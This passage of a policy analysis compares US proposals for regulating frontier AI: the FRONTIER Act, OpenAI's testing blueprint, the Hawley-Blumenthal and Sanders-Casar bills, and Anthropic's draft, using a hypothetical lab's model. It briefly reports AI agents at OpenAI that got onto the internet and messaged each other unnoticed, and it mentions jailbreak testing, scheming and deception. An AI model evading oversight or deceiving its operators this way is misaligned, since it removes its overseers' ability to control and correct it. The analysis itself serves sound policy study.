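If legislators had adopted all the safeguards in Anthropic's framework, the Agency would probably have had no grounds to act against Fable. It would have needed one of the listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant risk. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, and Anthropic says none found a jailbreak that worked broadly. Inaction would have been right if Amazon's discovery was minor, but if Sacks was right about it, the rule would have kept a dangerous model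 on sale.

Equal treatment would have required the Agency to hold GPT-5.5 to the same standard as Fable if it was as capable in the relevant respects. Court review would have given Anthropic a quick hearing. If the Agency had to sue, it would also have had to show a judge the evidence for the jailbreak, which Anthropic says it never received in writing.

These safeguards would not have helped with GPT-5.6, because they apply to formal remedies and officials can always make informal requests of a company. Congress could make such requests less coercive by requiring officials to disclose them, and the reasons for them, within a few weeks.

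A new law would also have to address existing export control law. If Commerce kept the power it claimed in June, an administration that could not prove its case under the new statute could send another letter instead. Congress could prevent this by limiting export controls to model weights, where Rozenshtein thinks they fit most naturally, and leaving the Agency to decide when a model is too dangerous for people to use.

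## The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would replace the Commerce Department's improvised power over AI models with a statutory one. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and would stop the government from using other laws for that purpose. The Secretary could therefore stop a release, but developers would not need permission to release a model.

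Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to back an AI bill that preempted state laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded her. On 4 June, six days before Amodei's essay, the two published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill limited to frontier models, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as cosponsors (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

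### Which developers it covers

The bill's text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report incidents |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor and register every year |
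| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator |

Alder, the imaginary established lab, would count as very large if it kept earning $6 billion a year and spending $4 billion a year on research for three years. Birch and Cedar have trained only models using fewer than 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not even use the emergency power against them. That power would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026 either, if Kaplan's figures are right.

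Daniel King, a research fellow at the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out that a new company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. Under the current text, a company with no revenue would not even count as "large". King would classify a developer as "very large" if it met either the revenue test or the spending test.

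### What developers would assess and publish

Every frontier developer would publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report would include any assessments of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework, and their results. A limited release to selected customers would count as a release, and publishing a model's weights would count as a substantial modification if it calls for a new risk assessment. A developer could delay publishing its report for security reasons if it sent the report to Commerce.

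Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to Commerce within 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for emergencies as in the three states. They would have to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so they would probably have to report all three hypothetical incidents used earlier to compare the state laws, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

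Large developers would have to follow a safety framework that meets minimum requirements set by Commerce. An outside auditor would check each year whether they had followed it. Developers would also send Commerce regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, much as California requires.

For very large developers, an evaluator would also judge whether the safeguards were good enough. A model's anticipated benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could permit a lot of risk. In the earlier pandemic example, Alder's model Heron causes 1,000 expected deaths a year, or $10 billion of harm at $10 million per death. If Heron's users gained $12 billion a year from it, the evaluator could pass the model, even though most of the people at risk had never used it.

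### How evaluators would get and lose a licence

The bill calls these evaluators independent verification organizations. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. Commerce, advised by expert panels, would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The system is close to the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed, except that the bill's evaluators could not impose requirements or collect fines.

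Developers would choose their own evaluators, so they could still shop for a lenient one. The main protection against this is that Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate fix. This gives evaluators a strong incentive to be strict, but only if someone discovers their mistakes. The bill also protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless victims can prove wilful misconduct. Hadfield and Clark's warning about credit rating agencies was partly about this kind of legal protection.

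Evaluators would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If an evaluator found that an earlier favourable judgment no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check another evaluator's findings.

The developer would have 14 days to describe how it planned to carry out the evaluator's recommendations, and the evaluator would have another seven to judge the plan. But the bill does not clearly require the developer to fix anything. It penalizes developers for violations such as not hiring an evaluator or refusing it access, but not for failing the assessment. Commerce might be able to close this gap, since its licensing rules must address circumstances "mandating corrective action".

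Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves developers to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a risky model. That is not quite right for the largest developers, because a licensed evaluator would also weigh them. But the developer could release the model whatever the evaluator concluded, unless the government stepped in.

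### The office in charge

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would write the rules, license evaluators and receive the reports. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would have certified the evaluators under the June draft, and King notes that the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2029. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI and authorises no money for the new office. Developers' registration fees could cover only the cost of the registry.

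The bill's text supports the criticism in the title of a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill gives the Under Secretary many duties, including writing three sets of rules in 180 days, but no staff or budget. Congress could provide the money separately, as it does for CAISI.

### How the Secretary could stop a model

The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip these steps if the danger was too urgent.

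The table shows how this might work if an evaluator found Heron dangerous.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator decides that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | Deadline for the evaluator to refer Heron to the Secretary |
| 4 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 14 | Deadline for Alder to request a hearing |
| 44 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision if Alder requested a hearing on day 14 |
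| 49 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 139 | A final order issued on day 49 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

The Secretary could act without waiting for an evaluator. In the example where the evaluator missed the danger and a national laboratory found it, the Secretary could act on the laboratory's results. The Secretary could also act before Heron's launch, because the definition of an imminent catastrophic risk includes an "impending" one.

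That definition is broad. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition would cover Heron as soon as it could materially help someone make a pathogen, even if nobody was planning an attack. Alder would reply that "imminent" must add a further requirement, since otherwise almost any catastrophic risk would justify an emergency order. The literal reading suits biological weapons, where waiting for signs of an attack could mean acting too late, but it gives a political appointee very wide discretion.

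Until the Secretary issued a final order, a judge could consider only a claim that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. A provisional order as short as the 18-day controls on Fable 5 could end before any judge had looked at the evidence.

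The bill does more to prevent officials from acting as Commerce did in June. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, and a developer could sue over any attempt. The clause covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, which might include informal pressure like the request to OpenAI. But officials could still use export controls for another stated reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign army.

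Courts could also stop a release, though more slowly. The US attorney general could ask a court to make a developer comply with its reporting duties and its own safety framework. If Alder had promised in its framework not to release a model as dangerous as Heron, a judge could hold it to that promise.

### Penalties and updates

Breaking the ordinary rules would cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, or about 6% of Alder's daily revenue. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day. If Heron brought in half of Alder's revenue, or about $8 million a day, keeping it on sale would lose money at the maximum penalty. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

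Commerce would review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. It would review the thresholds for coverage every two years, but could only raise them. This makes little sense for the compute threshold, because the bill tells Commerce to consider advances in training efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. King wants Commerce to be able to raise or lower the threshold, and would prefer to also cover models that score high on dangerous-capability tests.

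### What would happen to state laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and evaluations, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But California's law is already in force, so the state could argue that its obligations are not new. Congress could avoid that dispute by deleting "new" from the bill's wording.

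States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. California could therefore still bring a nuisance suit over Heron. A state might even be able to pass New York's original ban on unreasonably risky releases, because a ban is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

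ARI complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The public could report safety incidents confidentially, which would help some employees, but the bill does not forbid retaliation against employees who do so. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois might survive, since they do not clearly fall within the three areas.

A more serious problem is that preemption would take effect immediately, whereas large developers would have at least a year to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. Very large developers could wait until 18 months after enactment to hire an evaluator if Commerce took the full 180 days to write its licensing rules and licensed an evaluator that could take clients the same day. ARI expects the market for evaluators to take years to develop. Congress could solve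 this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement took effect.

The June draft's preemption was broader but would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The new clause is permanent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, warns that the ban on state laws would remain in force even if a court struck down the bill's disclosure duties. According to the post, one sentence tying the two together would fix this.

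### Supporters and critics

DLA Piper reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the June draft within hours. King says more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's preemption clause. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

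The revision won over some of these critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but in *What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office, he described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, considered it much better but still flawed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute also praised it but asked Congress to keep state laws until the federal replacements were ready.

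Some supporters made a free-market case for the bill. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation likes that it focuses on a handful of companies, leaves the rest of the industry alone and lets private evaluators update their methods. The Lexington Institute's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* supported the June draft, arguing that harm is more likely without a lasting policy and would increase calls for a moratorium on AI development.

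None of the supporters quoted in Trahan's release represents an AI developer. In August, ARI noted that the three leading developers had each published a blueprint for federal legislation.

### Progress in Congress

The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face hack, new rules on containing models. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in Energy and Commerce. None of the 11 other AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

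No committee is known to have voted on the FRONTIER Act by early December. ARI wrote in August that the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider frontier AI legislation, but the FRONTIER Act has no known Senate companion bill. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Compared with Anthropic's June framework

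Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credits the FRONTIER Act with licensing evaluators, which the Act's text confirms. He prefers how Anthropic's later draft bill handles automated AI research and containment failures. The FRONTIER Act never names automated research as a risk, but it addresses some of that risk indirectly, because evaluators would have to consider the dangers of internal use and the Secretary could suspend that use. Developers would have to report any loss of control, but they would not have to meet a specific standard for preventing one unless Commerce added it to the minimum requirements.

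| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of safety frameworks | Government sets minimum requirements | No minimum level of safety | FRONTIER |
| Licensing of evaluators | Required | Suggested | FRONTIER |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | FRONTIER |
| Loss of control | Always reportable | Reportable if it kills or injures someone | FRONTIER |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Biological and cyber | FRONTIER |
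| What the government can stop | Development, release and internal use | Release, and perhaps internal use | FRONTIER |
| Compute threshold | 10^26, can only rise | 10^25, reviewed every year | Anthropic |
| Who needs an evaluator | Very large developers | All covered developers | Anthropic |
| When evaluation starts | A year or more after enactment | Within six months | Anthropic |
| Automated research | Not named | One of the four risks | Anthropic |
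| Security | Safety framework must cover protection of weights | Wider protections and regular penetration tests | Anthropic |
| Whistleblowers | No protection from retaliation | Anonymous channels and protection from retaliation | Anthropic |
| When preemption starts | At once | After Congress enacts a rigorous federal system | Anthropic |

Under one of Anthropic's options, the Agency would have to win in court before it could restrict a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make the developer challenge an order already in force. The Act's approach would stop a dangerous model faster but give companies less protection from a hostile administration. The bill also lacks the equal-treatment rule that Anthropic suggests, so the Secretary could suspend Heron and leave an equally dangerous rival on sale. Adding that rule and letting a judge review provisional orders within days would remove much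 of the risk of abuse without delaying the first order.

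## Three other federal proposals: testing without a veto, approval before release, and a ban

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without permission, but the Commerce Secretary could stop it in an emergency. Three other federal proposals would also have the government test models, but they differ on what happens when a model looks dangerous. OpenAI would let the developer decide whether to release it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar a release only if the developer refused to cooperate with the testers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require approval for every advanced model and outlaw some models.

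The table shows what each proposal would mean for Heron, the model from the imaginary established lab Alder, if government testers examined the model before its release and judged it a serious biological weapons risk.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | Department of Energy | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| What Alder may do after the bad result | Release Heron, but publish the findings and its response | Release Heron | Neither release Heron nor keep it |
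| If the testers are late | Alder may release Heron | No deadline in the text | Alder must wait |

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The company wants Congress to turn the shared parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law and then preempt state laws on the same risks. The main addition to what the states require is a government test:

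1. Congress would make CAISI permanent and give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers.
2. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release.
3. CAISI would assess each model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk of the system as deployed, and could recommend changes.
4. The developer would decide whether to release the model. It would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.

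CAISI would have to finish within a period set by law. If it ran out of time because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI does not suggest a length for this period or a compute threshold for the models.

Private assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically examine the largest developers. They would look at models used internally and at progress towards recursive self-improvement, which a test tied to public releases would miss. Federal agencies could not use unevaluated frontier systems, so a developer that skipped the process would lose government customers.

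OpenAI gives several reasons for withholding a veto. It wants many sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". It wants to protect iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a model in stages and improving it as problems appear. It also thinks a new institution should take on duties gradually, as it gets the people and money for them.

These are reasonable concerns. Ten days after OpenAI published the blueprint, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on evidence that Anthropic says it never received in writing. An advisory body can do much less damage when it is wrong or when a president wants to punish a company. But iterative deployment works best when a company can undo its mistakes, and a company cannot take back a method for making a pathogen once its model has given it to someone.

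In the blueprint, OpenAI also writes that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, yet it would let a company overrule the government's testers on any particular model. These positions are compatible if "rules" means only general laws, but they conflict if voters expect the government to decide how much pandemic risk they should bear.

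### What Alder could do with a bad result

Suppose CAISI tests Heron in January and finds that people with basic laboratory training can use it to solve pathogen-production problems. CAISI recommends selling Heron only to vetted customers. Alder disagrees, publishes the findings with its reply, and puts Heron on general sale on 1 February.

The public would at least have the warning at launch, whereas in the earlier example based on Anthropic's framework, the evaluator's review did not appear until August. OpenAI's blueprint is better here because it clearly requires an outside test before release. But no official could act on the result, and attackers might learn from the published findings which model to try. A statute would have to let CAISI keep the dangerous details secret.

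After that, the main pressure on Alder would come from lawsuits and the risk to its reputation. OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harms, and a published government warning would be powerful evidence against a company that ignored it. But liability does little to deter companies from risking rare disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. In the earlier pandemic example, Heron's yearly risk of one in 1,000 meant $10 billion in expected harm. If Alder is worth $100 billion, its expected loss from lawsuits is at most $100 million a year, far less than the $3 billion Heron brings in.

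Informal pressure could still work. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when the White House asked it to, though officials had just used export controls against Anthropic.

### A gate that depends on its staff

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the blueprint line by line in June. She concluded that the "mandatory" testing is closer to "advisory" in practice, because developers must undergo it but don't have to act on the results. She compares the arrangement to a well-funded government red team attached to a disclosure requirement. She considers this workable for most risks, but thinks it is the weakest part of the plan for catastrophic ones, since neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit would undo a catastrophe.

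Her other main criticism is that the deadline would let developers release unexamined models whenever CAISI was overloaded. If each evaluation occupied ten people for a month, CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for about 43 technical staff, enough for four evaluations a month, or 48 a year. If six developers each submitted one model a month, 24 of the 72 models submitted each year would miss their evaluation. If CAISI had the $84 million that IFP estimates a fully equipped version would need, and spent it all on staff, it could employ 240 people and easily handle the work. Khan thinks a shortage of experts would limit CAISI more than a shortage of computing power, so the money might not be enough.

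The deadline also means developers would benefit from a weak CAISI. They could submit models when they knew it was busy, or answer the testers' questions slowly until time ran out. Khan proposes either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension seems better, provided the time CAISI spends waiting for the developer's answers doesn't count toward the limit. Developers would still know roughly when they could launch, but they would gain nothing from obstructing the test.

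Khan raises a different problem, which is who would write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with frontier developers, who would also supply the data. Whoever defines those measures largely decides what counts as dangerous, whatever the statute requires. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the labs' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision on their content.

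She also questions the need for private assessors. Governments usually certify private firms when there is too much work for officials, but she counts only about five frontier labs. Government testers might start sooner, and no developer would pay them. Her argument is convincing for evaluations before release but weaker for continuous checks inside the labs, which could take far more people.

Congress could preempt state laws in a single sentence, but reliable tests for loss of control might take years to develop. Khan warns of a gap in which the state laws are gone and the federal system cannot yet function, much like the one the FRONTIER Act would create. OpenAI writes that preemption should come with the comprehensive federal framework "in place", but does not specify whether that means enacted or working. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving state laws in force until CAISI had completed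 its first evaluations.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill on 29 September 2025, more than eight months before Amodei's essay. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) described the bill as a sign that members of both parties still wanted to address AI's biggest risks, even as the White House warned that regulation could slow innovation.

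Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a developer could deploy an advanced AI system only if it took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over the material the department requested. The bill sets no pass mark and gives nobody the power to refuse a release because of a bad result. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated the bill when it reported that a model would be kept off the market until it met safety criteria.

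The bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no revenue or spending test, so it would fully cover Birch, the newcomer without customers, if Birch trained a model that large. It might also cover a small firm that "substantially modifies" someone else's large model. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it. That makes the threshold much harder to update than the one in Anthropic's framework, which the Agency would review every year.

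The department could demand material from developers including a model's code, training data, weights and design details. Anthropic would guarantee evaluators access to a developer's models, but not to all of this material. With the weights, government scientists could remove Heron's safeguards and measure what an attacker might get from a stolen copy. But this would give thieves a second copy to target, and the bill contains no security standards for the department.

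The duty to cooperate begins when a developer takes steps to start a training run for a system intended for commercial use. The ban on deployment applies only when the developer gives access to someone outside the company, including by publishing the weights. The department could therefore examine a model that Alder used only internally, but the bill would not bar Alder from using it.

A developer that refused to cooperate, or deployed a model without cooperating, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no upper limit. For Birch, the minimum would come to $365 million a year. In the FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day is the maximum for an ordinary violation.

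### What the energy department could do about Heron

If the department's testers found that Heron could help someone make a pathogen, they would give Alder a formal report on the risk and recommend containment and mitigation measures. Alder could release Heron the day after reading the report, because it had taken part in the testing and supplied everything the department asked for. The bill also does not clearly require Alder to wait for the test to end before releasing Heron.

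The energy secretary might argue that a developer has not really participated until the testers finish, or might keep asking for material the testers still need. Either tactic could delay Heron, and the bill sets no deadline that would end the delay. But a court would probably not let the secretary use delay as a permanent veto, because the bill describes the mitigation measures as recommendations.

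The public might never learn about the danger, because the energy department's programme would offer classified testing and has no duty to publish its results. OpenAI's plan is stronger here because CAISI would publish its advice, so Alder could at least expect customers and journalists to ask why it had ignored that advice.

The senators designed the programme mainly to inform Congress. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) presents it as a way to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers. The department would have 90 days to start the programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it would update every year. The plan would have to recommend licensing requirements and certification procedures, so a true approval system might follow if Congress passed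 another law. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

The testers would collect data on problems as varied as threats to infrastructure, damage to labour markets, and scheming, in which a model deceives its designers or operators. "Loss of control" would cover any system that deviates from rules set by its designers or operators. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that swears after its developer told it not to. A definition this broad does little harm when it only guides research, but Congress would have to narrow it before using it to block a model.

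The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the latest action as the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If the bill became law, its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

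### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. They cited a series of incidents that summer. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or delay development if a model outran its safeguards, and they want to make such promises binding.

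According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as any system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' summary from early September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that included systems that merely match people across "a broad range" of tasks.

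The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This process is much closer to how the FAA certifies aircraft than anything in Anthropic's framework is.

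The compute threshold is nearly the same as in Anthropic's framework, but there is no financial test. The pause would therefore cover both Birch and Cedar, the small developer of open-weight models, which Anthropic would exempt. It might not stop them for long, since more efficient training could soon let them match the models of 2026 with less compute than the threshold.

A separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would catch some of those smaller models. Reporting on the bill identifies at least five of the six listed traits:

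- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- deceiving people
- changing its own functions.

The ban would cover any system that displayed even one of these traits. No person could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

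### What a ban would mean for Heron

Heron's help with biological weapons is a listed trait, so Alder would not need to wait for the department to weigh the risks and benefits. Alder could not sell the model or use it for its own research. The department could supervise the removal of the dangerous ability, and Alder could then apply for approval of the altered model. If the ability could not be removed, Alder would have to give up Heron.

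That would prevent a developer from releasing a model after government testers have warned against it, which both OpenAI's plan and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill permit. It would also solve the problem of dangerous models that their developers never sell.

The department would have difficulty deciding how much help is too much. A model that explains how viruses infect cells gives a would-be attacker some help, but so does a textbook. If the department counted any help, it could ban nearly every capable model. If it counted only help that lets a novice complete an attack, it would need the kind of test that evaluators are still developing. Removing Heron's ability to help attackers could also make it less useful for vaccine research, which draws on much of the same knowledge. Casar told reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, so he would presumably want the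 department to avoid this.

Under this bill, Alder would have to wait if the department had too few testers, whereas OpenAI's plan would let it go ahead. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to want the regulator well funded. But the president could prolong the pause by leaving the department understaffed, and would gain a great deal of influence over every company waiting for it to end.

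### Would it outlaw models already in use?

Reason argues that the bill would ban existing systems for what their successors might do. It relies on the sponsors' announcement of the bill's text, where they wrote that current models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. The bill also defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, a phrase with no obvious limit. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could not safely ignore whether its model had a listed trait.

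This reading of the text is hard to refute. Casar said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that does not rebut it. Small models would be exempt from the pause, but the ban depends on what a system can do, and merely possessing a banned system would be illegal. A business that had downloaded a capable open-weight model might risk prosecution.

The sponsors' better answer is that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that they expect companies to repair some models rather than destroy them. They could also accept that the bill covers current models, since they argue that companies have already lost control of some. Casar said in the announcement that Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". That position is coherent, but it means the bill would do more than stop a future superintelligence, and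 voters should know which products would disappear. A grace period for existing models and a measurable level for each trait would address much of the objection.

Other critics object to the permanent ban itself. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but thinks a permanent ban imposed by one country goes too far. Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF (2026) calls a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake because it would mean giving up medical progress, scientific research and lower costs for families. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the risks of superintelligence, praised the sponsors for raising the issue but wanted a more measured approach.

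Casar has acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, because developers abroad could continue. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. Such agreements would take years at best. The day before the bill's release, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

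Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill. According to the same article, the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had failed to agree on much milder rules.

### Casar's narrower plan

In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a day after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that the company's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

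In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement was an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans, Reason reported. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already announced plans for a broader AI bill that would temporarily ban recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

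A narrow ban would do nothing about Heron's biological risk. Alder could still sell the model to anyone, although it might not be able to use it to build a successor. The ban would address models that speed up research inside a company before any release, which is the danger Anthropic's framework handles least well.

But lawmakers would have to decide what to prohibit. Engineers already use AI to write code and plan experiments, so a ban on all AI assistance would stop most current research. A ban on systems that train a successor with no human involvement would be easy to avoid, since a company could have an employee approve each step without understanding it. When the interviewer asked Casar how a ban would work, he pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders, but that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

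Lawmakers could instead limit how much AI speeds up research. METR's estimate shows that an outside body can try to measure this, but METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Few companies would volunteer for the next study if a high figure could make their research illegal. A ban of this kind would need mandatory access for testers and an agreed way to measure the speedup. OpenAI's blueprint contains no ban, but it would have CAISI start work on the measurement as an urgent priority.

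## The draft bill Anthropic gave to Congress

In June Anthropic offered legislators several versions of a power to block dangerous models, but the draft bill it later gave to congressional offices contains only one. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. No other agency could suspend it. Many of the draft's harshest critics were AI safety advocates, who had wanted a blocking power for years.

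### How the text became public

Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says policymakers wanted to know what the June framework could look like as a bill. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he says the company shared the text with a small number of congressional offices already working on AI safety. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

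A LinkedIn post spread the 37-page document more widely on 19 October. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that the word "Anthropic" appears nowhere in it. Every page carries the words "Privileged & Confidential" and the date of the last edit, 29 September, the day Amodei signed the White House Accord. The text has no sponsor or bill number. The section for Congress's findings is empty, and penalty amounts and some time limits are blank or in brackets. The drafters had not chosen a title, but one candidate was the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety Act, or AEGIS Act.

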